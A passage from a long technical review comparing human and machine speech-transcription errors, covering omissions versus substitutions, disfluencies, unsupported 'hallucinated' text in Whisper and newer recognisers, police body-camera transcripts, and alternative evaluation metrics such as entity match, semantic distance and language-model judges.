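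Function words made up about 57% of the reference, and both transcribers made more errors on them than on any other class. But their error rate per word was usually the lowest of the three classes. The clearest difference was again in omissions, which the machine was 40% less likely to make on CallHome and 23% less likely to make on Switchboard.

Conversational words were the least common and had the highest error rate. The human transcribers left out 8% of them on Switchboard and more than 13% on CallHome. On CallHome, the machine left out 65% fewer of these words than the humans did but misrecognised 81% more. Mansfield suggests that the vendor's transcribers omitted conversational words partly because nobody had told them to include such words.

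Mansfield and colleagues point out that listeners use words such as "uh-huh" to follow a conversation even if they leave them out of a transcript. A dialogue system that works from text can't respond to a word its recogniser has missed, so its recogniser may need to transcribe these words more accurately than people do.

### How predictable the mistakes are

Mansfield and colleagues also asked whether the mistakes were more predictable than the words the speakers had said. They used surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is after the words before it:

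H(w) = −log₂ p(w | preceding words)

Here p is the probability that a language model gives to the word. A word with a probability of 1 in 8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1 in 64 has 6 bits. For each run of errors, they took the average surprisal per word and calculated

surprisal difference = surprisal of the reference − surprisal of the transcript

A positive result means the transcriber wrote something more predictable than what the speaker said. If the spoken word has a surprisal of 6 bits and the written word 3 bits, the difference is +3, and the language model assigns the written word eight times the probability of the spoken one.

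For substitutions, the average difference was 0.38 for the machine and 0.23 for the people. In Mansfield's dissertation, the figures are 0.39 and −0.05. Both versions suggest that the machine's substitutions tended more towards predictable wording than the people's did, but the effect is small on average, and the human figure clearly depends on details of the calculation. Mansfield and colleagues also warn that their language model resembled the one inside Microsoft's recogniser, so both would tend to give high probability to the same words.

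Individual mistakes show the tendency better. When a speaker talked about someone who "cut off his thumb", the machine wrote "calls his son", a more ordinary phrase. But the machine also made substitutions that were less predictable than the original. It gave a camper a "hard rough" that you crank up, where the speaker had said "hard roof". A human transcriber made a mistake with a similar surprisal difference, describing music as "more of a college sound" instead of "college town". Mansfield thinks the human mistakes fit better with knowledge of the world in a way that the language model's probabilities don't capture. But a few chosen examples can't show how common the difference is.

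The inserted words differed too. People mostly added very common words such as "a" and "the", which make a sentence more grammatical. The machine added those about as often, but it also added a longer list of uncommon words from misrecognitions like "jazz exercise".

### Why the two teams disagreed

Stolcke and Droppo's lists rank mistakes by how often they occur, so they mostly contain common words. If speakers use a word 1,000 times and a transcriber misses 2% of those occurrences, the 20 omissions are enough to put the word in the top ten for either people or the machine on Switchboard. A word that occurs twice can't reach the list even if the transcriber misses it both times. The machine could therefore misrecognise every rare word in the test and still have a list that looks like the human one.

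Zayats, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors*, confirmed the effect of frequency on a much larger sample, 1.3 million words from Switchboard. For most words, the number of times human transcribers missed them was roughly proportional to how often they occurred. They also warn that the counts in the top-ten lists are too small to be reliable. For example, the vendor's most common insertion on CallHome, "I", occurs only 10 times.

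Error rates by word class avoid this problem because they divide errors by the number of opportunities to make them. They are also more sensitive to a tendency spread over hundreds of words, none of which the transcriber often gets wrong.

The two teams also tested different things. Stolcke and Droppo's significance tests compared the total number of errors, which the parity experiment had already shown to be close, while Mansfield and colleagues tested deletions, substitutions and insertions separately.

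Their results conflict less than their conclusions do. The people missed or misrecognised runs of reference words made up entirely of function words 963 times, and the machine did so 981 times. The figures for content words were 427 and 482, and for conversational words 395 and 336. So the people and the machine had trouble with each class in similar numbers of places, as Stolcke and Droppo's lists suggest. In those places, the people left words out more often than the machine did, while the machine more often wrote a different word.

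Mansfield and colleagues think the machine's missing and extra words are more evenly balanced because it was tuned for the lowest total error rate. Their comparison covers only one vendor and one recogniser. It clearly shows that people and the machine made different mistakes in Microsoft's experiment despite equal error rates, but Appen's transcripts make it unsafe to conclude that people in general omit words where machines replace them.

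### Human errors around disfluencies

Zayats and colleagues studied where people make mistakes transcribing spontaneous speech, especially around disfluencies, where a speaker repeats, corrects or abandons something. They compared two human transcripts of 1,126 Switchboard calls, an earlier version and Mississippi State University's careful correction of it. They set aside some differences that only reflected different transcription rules and counted the rest as mistakes in the earlier transcript.

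In one call, the speaker said "and also the whole the whole thing", but the earlier transcript has "and also the whole whole thing". The transcriber noticed the repetition but left out the second "the".

To measure whether such places attract errors, Zayats and colleagues calculated

PMI = log [P(type of speech | error) / P(type of speech)]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero if a type of speech has its normal share of the errors, positive if it has more and negative if it has less. For words that transcribers left out, PMI was 0.70 in the abandoned part of a correction, 0.61 in repetitions and 0.49 where the speaker dropped a sentence and started again. In fluent speech it was −0.19. Transcribers were also more likely to add words around disfluencies, but for corrections and repetitions this effect was weaker than for omissions, at 0.22 each.

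Ordinary transcripts leave out many disfluencies. In a sample of 453 sentences that Zayats and colleagues checked by hand, the earlier transcripts showed only about 72% of the points where speakers interrupted themselves. The researchers conclude that listeners often miss repetitions but seem to notice when speakers correct themselves. The evidence for that contrast is mixed, since the earlier transcripts missed repetitions and corrections at similar rates in the hand-checked sample.

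Some of these omissions may be deliberate tidying or typing slips rather than mishearings. Mansfield therefore played sentences from Switchboard to 76 people online and asked them to choose between two written versions, one correct and one with a mistake. Listeners chose the correct version 53% of the time for sentences that a transcriber had previously got wrong, hardly better than guessing, and 85% of the time for other sentences. They were also more likely to choose the wrong version if it was more predictable than the correct one.

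The experiment suggests that many of the original mistakes were in passages that are hard to hear. It also shows that people, like machines, tend to prefer likely words. One human transcriber in Mansfield's data wrote "that's a good point" for "that's good point". In 2026, Harrington and colleagues found that their recogniser also added an "a", changing "for long time" to "for a long time".

### Error profiles of newer recognisers

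Speech recognition has changed a lot since Microsoft's 2016 system, which combined the output of many separate models. In recent systems, the mix of errors varies widely with the recordings. The table shows each type of error as a percentage of all errors, calculated from the published rates where necessary.

| Transcriber and material | Wrong words (%) | Missing words (%) | Extra words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
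| Microsoft's vendor, 2016, CallHome | 36 | 58 | 6 |
| Microsoft's system, 2016, CallHome | 58 | 29 | 13 |
| CrisperWhisper, British conversation | 59 | 37 | 4 |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo, FM religious radio | 34 | 31 | 35 |
| Gemini, English dictation in a quiet room | 30 | 16 | 54 |
| Gemini, dictation in other languages | 73 | 19 | 8 |

The third row comes from Harrington and colleagues, who tested a version of Whisper designed to keep hesitations. The model's share of extra words is low partly because they counted a misheard phrase as one substitution, however many words the model wrote. The Gemini rows come from Mansoor and colleagues, who scored Google's model against a script, so some of its extra words in English may be words the reader said by mistake.

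The radio figures come from Bestvater and colleagues. In their results, substitutions are the largest error type in only 8 of 20 groups of recordings, although they write that substitutions dominated in most groups. They could also have broken down human errors by type, using the 100 clips that two people transcribed, but they published only the total.

Some newer systems leave out the same things that Microsoft's human transcribers did. *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (2026) reports that three sizes of Whisper had word error rates of 8.6% to 10.1% on spontaneous speech by elderly people. Missing words accounted for 4.1 to 4.6 percentage points of those rates, and the models were especially likely to drop hesitations and other disfluencies. In Harrington and colleagues' transcripts, about 30% of deletions occurred at disfluencies, even though the recogniser was built to preserve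 hesitations.

Rare words remain a weakness for machines. Content words made up almost half of the substitutions in the British recordings. The machine transcribed "Gurmukhi", the script used for Punjabi in India, as "good monkey". It was inconsistent even with names it could recognise, getting "Bradford" right 12 times out of 16 and "Leicester" 8 times out of 13.

*Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) directly compares current recognisers with people. Twenty volunteers from varied backgrounds transcribed English recordings averaging 11 seconds, some clean, some noisy and some processed by noise-removal software. They could replay the recordings and mark words they couldn't understand. On the clean recordings, the volunteers averaged 95.1% accuracy (100% minus the word error rate), compared with 97.0% for NVIDIA's Parakeet and 98.1% for Whisper large-v3-turbo. On the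 noisy recordings, the volunteers' accuracy fell to 85.6%, while Parakeet reached 95.0% and Whisper 94.1%.

The result shows that the machines can be far more robust to noise than ordinary listeners, but not how they compare with a careful expert, because the volunteers were not professional transcribers. The study also gives a newer version of Stolcke and Droppo's correlation. Across individual recordings, the correlation with human accuracy was 0.81 for Parakeet and 0.82 to 0.87 for the Whisper models, compared with 0.73 and 0.74 for two simpler recognisers. Part of this agreement must come from mixing clean and damaged recordings, since damage makes transcription harder for both people and machines.

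People and machines can make different mistakes even when they are similarly accurate on the same recordings. In a larger set of processed recordings, de Oliveira and colleagues found that Whisper models made the fewest deletions of the recognisers they tested but the most insertions when the original noise was loud. Sometimes a model repeated the same words so many times that the error rate for one recording passed 2,000%. The researchers did not break down the volunteers' errors by type, but a person is very unlikely to repeat words in this way.

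Overlapping voices are another source of machine errors. *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* (2025) describes a manual check of 200 utterances that Whisper and a human transcriber had transcribed differently. In a third of them, Whisper's version was still accurate enough for many purposes, with differences such as "yep" for "yup" or "a cupcake" for "the cupcake". But when two people spoke at once, Whisper sometimes failed to transcribe both correctly, and errors were more likely when the voices were closer in loudness.

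Harrington and colleagues also recorded what their machine did in 69 places where the three researchers could not agree on a reliable interpretation of the speech, even after several rounds of listening to good recordings. The machine wrote words for 57 of them and nothing for the other 12, without marking the gaps.

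## Fluent text that the recording does not support

Some of the words that Harrington and colleagues' recogniser wrote for unintelligible speech may be right, but nobody can check them. The error is clearer when a recording contains only silence or noise and the transcript contains a sentence. Researchers usually call this a hallucination, which *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) defines as fluent, coherent output with no connection to the input. A plainer name is unsupported text, meaning words that nothing in the recording supports. A mishearing such as "good monkey" for "Gurmukhi" is different because it resembles what the speaker said.

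### Why a recogniser writes during silence

Whisper and many other recent recognisers write a transcript one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step, the model gives every possible next word a probability based on the recording, x, and the words it has already written. The probability of the whole transcript is the product of these steps:

p(w₁, …, wₙ | x) = p(w₁ | x) · p(w₂ | x, w₁) · … · p(wₙ | x, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

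Many speech recognition models write a transcript one item at a time, based on how probable each possible next item is, and finish with a marker that ends the transcript. Clear speech makes one word far more probable than the rest. Silence or noise contains little information about words, so the probabilities depend mostly on which words tended to follow which in the training data. Some models can even write a number that researchers have silenced in the recording.

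Suppose a recording is silent. At the first step, the end marker has a probability of 0.3 and "thank" has 0.4, so a recogniser that always takes the most probable item writes "thank". After that, "you" might have a probability of 0.95, "for" 0.6, "watching" 0.9 and the end marker 0.9. The whole sentence has a probability of about 0.18, less than the 0.3 for an empty transcript. But the recogniser never compares the two, and after the first wrong step, each later word is a sensible continuation of the words before it.

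Earlier output can also make a model repeat itself, because a phrase that has just appeared twice becomes more likely to appear again. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) says this dependence on earlier output worsens Whisper's problem with unsupported text. Whisper processes long recordings in 30-second windows and can use the text from one window as context for the next. Cochran, Dodson and Nore (2026), in *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context*, note that Whisper's designers switch off this context when the output seems unreliable, because it spreads errors.

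In Microsoft's 2016 system, by contrast, every word in a candidate transcript had to match a stretch of audio, in order. A four-word sentence would have matched silence poorly, and a good language model score could rarely have made up for that. De Oliveira and colleagues point out that models of Whisper's type have no such ordering constraint. This lets them translate speech as well as transcribe it, but it also lets the text continue after the speech has stopped. The older design still produced extra words, often as part of a recognition error like "jazz exercise".

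Bad training data can contribute too. *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* describes recognisers trained on audiobooks with deliberately mismatched transcripts. The mismatches were associated with different mixes of errors.

### The 2024 study of Whisper

The best-known figures are for a 2023 version of Whisper. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's online service on interviews from AphasiaBank, a research archive. Some speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the others were a control group. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of speech by 437 people into 13,140 clips, each about a sentence long.

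The researchers ran every clip through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. A program then picked out clips where the two transcripts differed by several words and Whisper had written more words than the human transcript contained. The researchers checked these by hand. For example, one person said "pick the bread and peanut butter". In April, Whisper added an instruction to combine softened butter in a mixing bowl, and in May it added one about dipping sticks in egg wash. Because the search relied on invented text changing between runs, it missed any invention that was identical in both, so the count is probably too low.

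Whisper wrote unsupported text for 187 clips (1.4%) in at least one of the two runs, or about one clip for every 13 minutes of recording. Across both runs, 312 of the 26,280 transcripts (1.2%) contained such text.

Koenecke and colleagues also coded the harm that each passage might do:

| Type of harm | Share of affected transcripts (%) | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 19 | physical violence, sexual innuendo, stereotypes |
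| False associations | 13 | made-up names, relationships or health conditions |
| False authority | 8 | thanks to viewers, website addresses, phrases typical of online presenters |
| Any of these | 38 | |

In one clip, a speaker said that someone had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, and Whisper added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". The percentages describe what the text contained and don't measure how often it hurt anyone. Many of the other passages were repetitions or harmless additions.

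Phrases such as "Thank you for watching!" suggest that Whisper learned from video captions. Koenecke and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube videos. OpenAI used those transcripts to train GPT-4, so the reports are only indirect evidence about Whisper's own training data.

Unsupported text appeared in 1.7% of clips from people with aphasia and 1.2% from the control group. The gap was slightly wider, at 1.8% and 1.1%, when the researchers matched the groups for age, education and other characteristics. They suspected that long pauses caused the gap, because 41% of the average aphasia clip contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% for the control group. But pauses probably explain only part of it. In the researchers' statistical model, a difference of 26 percentage points in silence raises the odds of unsupported text by about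 30%. Aphasia itself raises them by a further 44%, although the evidence for this effect is weak.

By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, it still produced unsupported text for only 12 of the 187 clips. Five other companies' services produced none. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time, but they had chosen the clips because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison favoured its competitors.

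The same team later tested all six companies' services on longer clips. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) confirmed unsupported text in 56 of 6,185 Whisper transcripts, or at least 0.9%, and again found none in the other services' transcripts. Of the 56 cases, 53 involved speakers with aphasia. This study also used transcripts from 2023, so it doesn't show how current services perform.

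### Rates in newer recognisers

Later research found unsupported text in other companies' models. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) tested seven recognisers that had low error rates on the Open ASR Leaderboard in June 2025. They ran the models on 57,390 short segments of company calls with investors, then selected 3,611 from those where the models disagreed most. Two people compared each transcript with the audio and marked any text that didn't resemble the sounds, and a third settled their disagreements.

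| Recogniser | Selected clips with unsupported text (%) | Share of unsupported passages from the model's ten commonest phrases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CrisperWhisper | 21.4 | 48 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 23.8 | 59 |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 29.4 | 66 |
| Canary-1B-Flash | 30.4 | 34 |
| Canary-1B | 33.6 | 44 |
| Parakeet | 33.7 | 83 |
| Whisper large-v2 | 43.8 | 53 |

The researchers deliberately chose difficult clips, so these rates do not represent everyday use. But even if no other segments in the collection contained unsupported text or loops, between 1.3% and 2.6% of all segments would be affected, depending on the model.

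Most of the passages were short, and "you", "thank you" and "okay" were among the most common in every model. Barański and colleagues asked a language model, GPT-4o mini, to rate how serious the passages were. It rated more than a quarter as severe, even for the models that mainly added harmless words, but its ratings don't measure how readers would react.

Parakeet's results also show that the explanation based on word order is incomplete. Parakeet's design ties the text to the order of the sounds more closely than Whisper's does, and Parakeet had the lowest rate of loops, at 0.2%, but it still wrote unsupported words for a third of the selected clips.

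Tests on recordings without speech are simpler to score, because any text is unsupported. Their results vary widely:

- *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a rate of 40.3% for Whisper large-v3, from *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025).
- Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured 86.9% for the same model on their test set. They lowered it to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal activity, with a small loss of accuracy on speech.
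- *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech rather than OpenAI's model, reports rates of 25% to 29% for versions of Qwen3-ASR, FunASR and Seed-ASR. A model trained to detect uncertain audio had a rate of 4.5%.

The way a service runs a model also affects whether it returns text that nobody spoke. Mansoor and colleagues tested ten clips of silence or background noise in late 2026. OpenAI's Whisper service for uploaded files returned text for all ten, mostly "you" and "Thank you for watching", while its live Whisper service returned nothing for any of them.

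Difficult speech also produces high rates of unsupported text. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) tested Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B, two language models that accept audio. Unsupported text was rare on speeches from the European Parliament but reached 20% on CallHome conversations. Automatic scores for wording and meaning determined which text was labelled unsupported, so the labels may include some badly misheard speech. Cochran and colleagues ran two commercial systems, gpt-4o-transcribe and gemini-2.5-flash, on 19 sides of worn interview cassettes from the 1970s and 1980s. Loops or other failures pushed the error rate above 100% on five sides for one system and on one side for the other.

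These errors are much rarer in good recordings. In about 65 minutes of clear British conversation, Harrington and colleagues found only one such error, a fifteen-word utterance that the recogniser wrote twice. None of these studies measured how often professional transcribers write a sentence that nobody said, so there is no human baseline for these errors.

### People and machines on noisy and processed speech

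The 2026 listening experiment by de Oliveira and colleagues compares people and machines on damaged audio, although it doesn't count unsupported text separately. The 20 volunteers each transcribed three clean recordings, three noisy ones and three outputs from each of five noise-removal programs. The table compares their word accuracy with that of three recognisers.

| Recording | Volunteers (%) | Parakeet (%) | Whisper large-v3-turbo (%) | QuartzNet, a simpler recogniser (%) |
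|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.1 | 97.0 | 98.1 | 94.6 |
| Noisy | 85.6 | 95.0 | 94.1 | 58.2 |
| Processed by NCSN++M | 81.2 | 89.8 | 91.4 | 71.2 |
| Processed by SE-Mamba | 77.7 | 87.2 | 86.7 | 72.7 |
| Processed by StoRM | 76.7 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 66.2 |
| Processed by SB-SGMSE+ | 76.1 | 85.2 | 84.7 | 62.3 |
| Processed by SGMSE+ | 69.0 | 73.4 | 77.9 | 59.7 |

Every noise-removal program made the speech harder to transcribe for the volunteers and for the two stronger recognisers. SGMSE+ harmed transcription the most, although its output scored best on an automatic measure of sound quality that doesn't use the clean original. SGMSE+ generates new audio from the noisy recording, and the result can sound clean while containing the wrong speech sounds. A transcriber could then transcribe the processed recording accurately and still misreport what the speaker said.

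De Oliveira and colleagues set the minimum accuracy for a recording at zero, so a transcript with an error rate above 2,000% counted the same as an empty one. This stops a few loops from dominating Whisper's averages, but it also hides how severe those failures are.

### The option to mark speech as incomprehensible

The researchers told the volunteers to use a special tag for speech they couldn't understand. The tag lets readers distinguish words the volunteers heard from speech they couldn't make out, which an ordinary transcript doesn't allow. Readers can also use it to find the parts of the recording they need to check.

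Word error rate gives no credit for tagging a word instead of guessing it. A tag that stands for one word adds one error, either as a substitution if the scorer keeps the tag or as a deletion if the scorer removes it. A guess with probability p of being right adds 1 − p errors on average, so guessing a word always scores at least as well as tagging it.

The best choice changes if a wrong word does more harm than a marked gap. If it does c times as much harm, guessing is better only when

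c(1 − p) < 1, or p > 1 − 1/c

With c = 5, a transcriber should guess only when more than 80% sure. De Oliveira and colleagues do not report how often the volunteers used the tag, so it is unclear how much of the machines' lead comes from guessing at words that the volunteers tagged. The instruction could also help explain differences between human baselines, since some transcribers tend to leave out words they are unsure of.

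### Police body-camera footage

Police recordings often contain noise and several voices, and the transcripts can become evidence. *AI vs. human transcription* (Reid, Abeyta and colleagues, 2026) compared machine transcripts with human-edited ones for 176 body-camera videos from a large US police department. The videos covered 73 incidents and lasted about 23 hours in total.

The machine transcripts contained much of the same wording as the human-edited ones, but their speaker labels were noticeably less accurate, especially in complex encounters with several people. Attributing a statement to the wrong speaker can change its meaning even if every word is correct. "I hit him first" has very different consequences coming from a suspect than from a witness. Standard word error rate ignores speaker labels, so it would not count the wrong attribution as an error.

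Reid and colleagues consider machine transcripts suitable for searching large collections but not for replacing human transcription where it matters who said what. Their metrics measure how similar the texts are, so they don't show how often the machine invented a passage. If the human editors started from machine drafts, the measured similarity may also be too high.

*Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025), an earlier study of this kind of footage, reports that two small Whisper models performed well on routine traffic stops but repeated phrases or missed important details in chaotic scenes. In 20 transcripts, the models averaged 549 and 459 repeated lines. Current systems are stronger, so these counts mainly show the risk of using small models on difficult recordings.

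### One invented sentence in 5,000 words

Suppose a 5,000-word transcript contains one invented ten-word sentence. Its ten words count as ten insertions, so they add

10 / 5,000 = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points

to the word error rate. A system at 5.0% would move to 5.2%, exactly as if it had added ten harmless instances of "the". On Switchboard, two such sentences would almost equal Microsoft's lead in 2016.

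A transcript with a low error rate can still contain text that the recording does not support. Barański and colleagues found such text in transcripts with error rates as low as 6.25%. Their best detector, which used Whisper's internal activity, found 58.5% of the affected clips in the test, and only 54% of the clips it flagged were affected.

A reader without the recording can judge a transcript only by its grammar and sense. A gap often breaks a sentence, and a tag makes the gap obvious, but an invented sentence can be grammatical and fit the subject. In an example from Mei and colleagues, a speaker described falling ill with a virus, and Whisper added that the speaker took "Hyperactivated Antibiotics". The odd name might make a reader suspicious, but the name of a real drug probably wouldn't. Barański and colleagues found that using a language model to measure how predictable a text is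 barely helped to separate transcripts with unsupported text from the others.

Missing text can also be hard to notice. Mansoor and colleagues point out that a transcript with its ending cut off may look complete. A marked gap is easier to notice than invented text, but a missing sentence between two complete ones may be as hard to detect as an invented one.

None of these studies tested the difference directly by giving readers matched transcripts, some with gaps and others with invented sentences. *Calm-Whisper* asserts that reviewers can usually recognise unsupported text in speech and remove it. The closest evidence, which concerns mistakes in general, gives reason to doubt this. Harrington and colleagues describe a pilot study in which people checked machine transcripts of clear recordings. Wrong place names and pronouns caused particular problems, and fewer than half of the participants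 corrected them. Reading a transcript while listening can also influence what people hear. When Harrington and colleagues corrected their own recogniser's output, they missed several errors in the first rounds despite extensive training in phonetics.

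## Measures that separate harmless from serious errors

Several measures are designed to separate serious errors from harmless ones, which word error rate cannot do. Some cover only the words a task depends on, some compare the meaning of the system's output with that of the reference transcript, and others use a person or a language model to judge how much an error matters. All of them need a reference transcript, so mistakes in the reference distort their results too.

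### Exact values

Someone who dictates an email address needs every character to be right and may not care about the rest of the sentence. Zhong and Bezzam (2026), in *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*, describe a test of such values, which the leaderboard added in December 2026. It has 300 recordings of English workplace speech containing 1,482 marked values, such as phone numbers, file paths and options for computer commands. The score is

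entity match = values recoverable from the transcript / values marked in the reference

Whisper large-v3 and NVIDIA's Parakeet both had word error rates near 10% on these recordings, but Whisper preserved 87.31% of the values and Parakeet 78.81%. Whisper lost 188 values and Parakeet lost 314.

The leaderboard uses a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, as a judge that gives credit for a value if the transcript contains it in any unambiguous form. An exact string search would reject many correct values. For example, a transcript might contain the command option "--dry-run" or the words "dash dash dry run", and a reader could recover the option from either.

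Recognisers make most of their errors on a few kinds of value. Vals AI's *VoiceCodeBench* page, updated in August 2026, reports that they recovered 98% to 99% of dates, plain numbers and percentages, but only 62% of email addresses, 52% of file paths and 46% of web addresses. The most accurate system, GPT Live Transcribe, preserved 91.36% of all values but had a "task success rate" of only 67.67%. That rate equals 203 of 300 recordings, so Vals AI apparently counts a recording as a success only if every value in it is right. With about five values per recording, losing 9% of values is enough to make roughly a third of the recordings fail.

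Entity match covers only the values that annotators have marked. A missing "not" would leave the score unchanged, and so would an invented sentence, unless that sentence made one of the marked values ambiguous.

### Distance in meaning

A language model can turn a sentence into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Kim, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Distance*, used this to compare a transcript with its reference. They ran both texts through a model called RoBERTa, averaged its output over each text to get one list of 768 numbers, and calculated

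SemDist = 1 − (r · h) / (‖r‖ ‖h‖)

Here r is the embedding of the reference and h is that of the transcript. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, so identical texts have a distance of 0. For the reference "this is a cat", the transcripts "this is the cat" and "this is a cap" both have a word error rate of 25%, but the distance is 0.0077 for the first and 0.0157 for the second.

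Kim and colleagues also tested whether the distance matters when the word error rate stays the same. They took transcripts with an error rate of 7.44% and replaced the real errors with an equal number of artificial ones. Random wrong words raised the average distance from 0.0033 to 0.0044, and a program's score for finding names in the text fell from 0.747 to 0.590. Milder errors, such as an added "a" or two words in the wrong order, lowered the distance to 0.0028 and raised the score to 0.846. This is good evidence that transcripts with equal error rates can differ greatly in usefulness, but weaker evidence for the distance as a measure, because the mild errors were of a kind that rarely damages a name.

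People's ratings are a more direct test. In *Evaluating User Perception of Speech Recognition System Quality with Semantic Distance Metric* (Kim, Le and colleagues, 2021), annotators listened to recordings and gave about 71,000 ratings of transcripts, on a four-point scale from an exact match to nonsense. The ratings correlated at 0.36 with word error rate and at 0.47 to 0.59 with four versions of SemDist.

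The table scores three transcripts of the request "set an alarm for 7 am". Kim and colleagues published the first two distances, multiplied by 1,000 for readability. The third row is an illustration with an invented distance. The entity match column assumes that the time is the only marked value.

| Transcript | WER (%) | Entity match (%) | SemDist × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| set a alarm for 7 am | 16.7 | 100 | 0.7 |
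| cancel an alarm for 7 am | 16.7 | 100 | 38.0 |
| set an alarm for 11 am | 16.7 | 0 | 5.0 (invented) |

Word error rate gives all three the same score. Entity match separates the wrong time from the others but misses "cancel". Semantic distance picks out "cancel", but its invented figure for the wrong time is low because two requests for an alarm mean much the same apart from the hour. Published examples show the same weakness. For the reference "she is so cute", the transcript "he is so cute" had a distance of only 0.0031, less than half that of "this is the cat".

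The size of the distance is also hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues used the ratings to estimate that people find a transcript good enough at a scaled distance of about 50 and nonsensical above 200. If those levels apply to the version of SemDist in the table, "cancel an alarm" would count as good enough.

### Turning a distance back into an error rate

An error rate is easier to understand than a distance, so some researchers have tried to combine the two. Bañeras-Roux and colleagues scored their French recogniser with an "embedding error rate", a word error rate in which a substitution counts as 0.1 errors instead of 1 if the embeddings of the two words have a cosine similarity above 0.4. It has a correlation of 0.97 with ordinary word error rate, so it adds little new information. It also depends on embeddings of single words, which tend to be close for words that people use in similar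 contexts, so "Tuesday" for "Thursday" would probably count as only 0.1 errors.

Bañeras-Roux, Rouvier and colleagues (2026), in *A Paradigm for Interpreting Metrics and Identifying Critical Errors*, propose counting only the corrections a transcript needs before its meaning is acceptable. Their minimum-edit method works as follows:

1. Align the transcript with the reference and list the errors.
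2. Choose a threshold, θ, below which a semantic distance counts as acceptable.
3. If the uncorrected transcript is already below θ, the score is 0.
4. Otherwise, try correcting each error alone, then every pair, then every group of three, until some version falls below θ. The score is the number of corrections in that version.

The caller said "the train to Leeds leaves at nine on Tuesday morning", and the recogniser wrote "train to Leeds leaves at five on a Tuesday morning". Suppose, with invented figures, that the scaled distance is 40 and the threshold is 10. Restoring "the" or removing "a" might lower the distance to 39, while changing "five" to "nine" lowers it to 6. That one correction brings the distance below the threshold, so the score is 1 error in 10 words, or 10%, compared with a word error rate of 30%.

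A transcript with n errors has 2ⁿ possible sets of corrections, which is 8 for the train example but over a million for 20 errors. Testing each error separately would be faster, but the effect of one correction can depend on the others. If the reference has "state-of-the-art" as one word and the transcript has it as four, correcting only the first word gives "state-of-the-art of the art", which is worse than the uncorrected transcript.

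Bañeras-Roux and colleagues tested the method on HATS, a dataset of human preferences. At least five people read each of 900 French reference transcripts alongside two flawed machine versions and chose the better version. When they all agreed, semantic distance matched their choice in 88.8% of cases and word error rate in 62.5%. The minimum-edit method matched it in 67.9% of cases when correcting whole words and 79.4% when correcting characters. The last two figures are probably optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best results on the same data. With a far too lenient threshold, agreement for whole words fell to 30.9% because most transcripts needed no corrections and tied at zero.

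Semantic distance therefore loses most of its advantage when it becomes a count. Bañeras-Roux and colleagues suggest that readers respond more to the severity of errors than to the number of severe ones.

### Language models as judges

A language model can also compare the transcripts directly. In *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models* (2026), Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues gave several models the HATS references and pairs of transcripts, with one worked example. Each model had to explain its reasoning and then choose transcript A or B. The table shows how often each method agreed with the human choice and how often it gave both transcripts the same score.

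| Method | Agreement where people were unanimous (%) | Ties (%) | Agreement on all pairs (%) | Ties (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 63 | 23 | 49 | 28 |
| Character error rate | 77 | 17 | 60 | 22 |
| Best semantic distance | 90 | 0 | 73 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B as judge | 92 | – | 78 | – |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 94 | – | 79 | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B as judge | 50 | – | 47 | – |

Ties explain much of word error rate's low agreement with readers. In short sentences, two transcripts often have the same number of wrong words, and the table counts every tie as a failure. If a coin toss settled the ties, word error rate would agree with unanimous readers about 75% of the time and character error rate about 86%. The best judges would still beat word error rate, but by about 20 points instead of 31. A very small model is useless as a judge, since guessing would score 50%.

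Results for English are similar, though they don't yet include language-model judges. In *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation*, Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues (2026) had 119 people compare pairs of transcripts of read audiobooks. Their judgments were unanimous for 48.1% of the 1,000 pairs. Word error rate matched those unanimous judgments 75.47% of the time, and character error rate 86.28%. The best version of semantic distance did slightly better than character error rate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sharma and colleagues recommend character error rate as the default measure, with a semantic measure as a second check. Character error rate can still understate a serious error, because "now" for "not" counts as only one wrong letter.

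Choosing the better of two transcripts doesn't show whether either is usable. *mu-bench* (Li and Ray, 2026) rates each transcript separately. Its test has 4,270 utterances from 250 phone calls in English, Spanish, Turkish, Vietnamese and Mandarin, in which people played customers of an automated bank. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, first rewrites the recogniser's output in the format of the reference, then rates the result as having a significant error, a minor error or none. An error is significant if it substantially changes the meaning or misspells any part of a name, address, code or similar input. The utterance error rate is the share of utterances with a significant error, averaged over the five languages.

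To check the judge, one native speaker per language rated a total of 1,847 transcripts. Li and Ray measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

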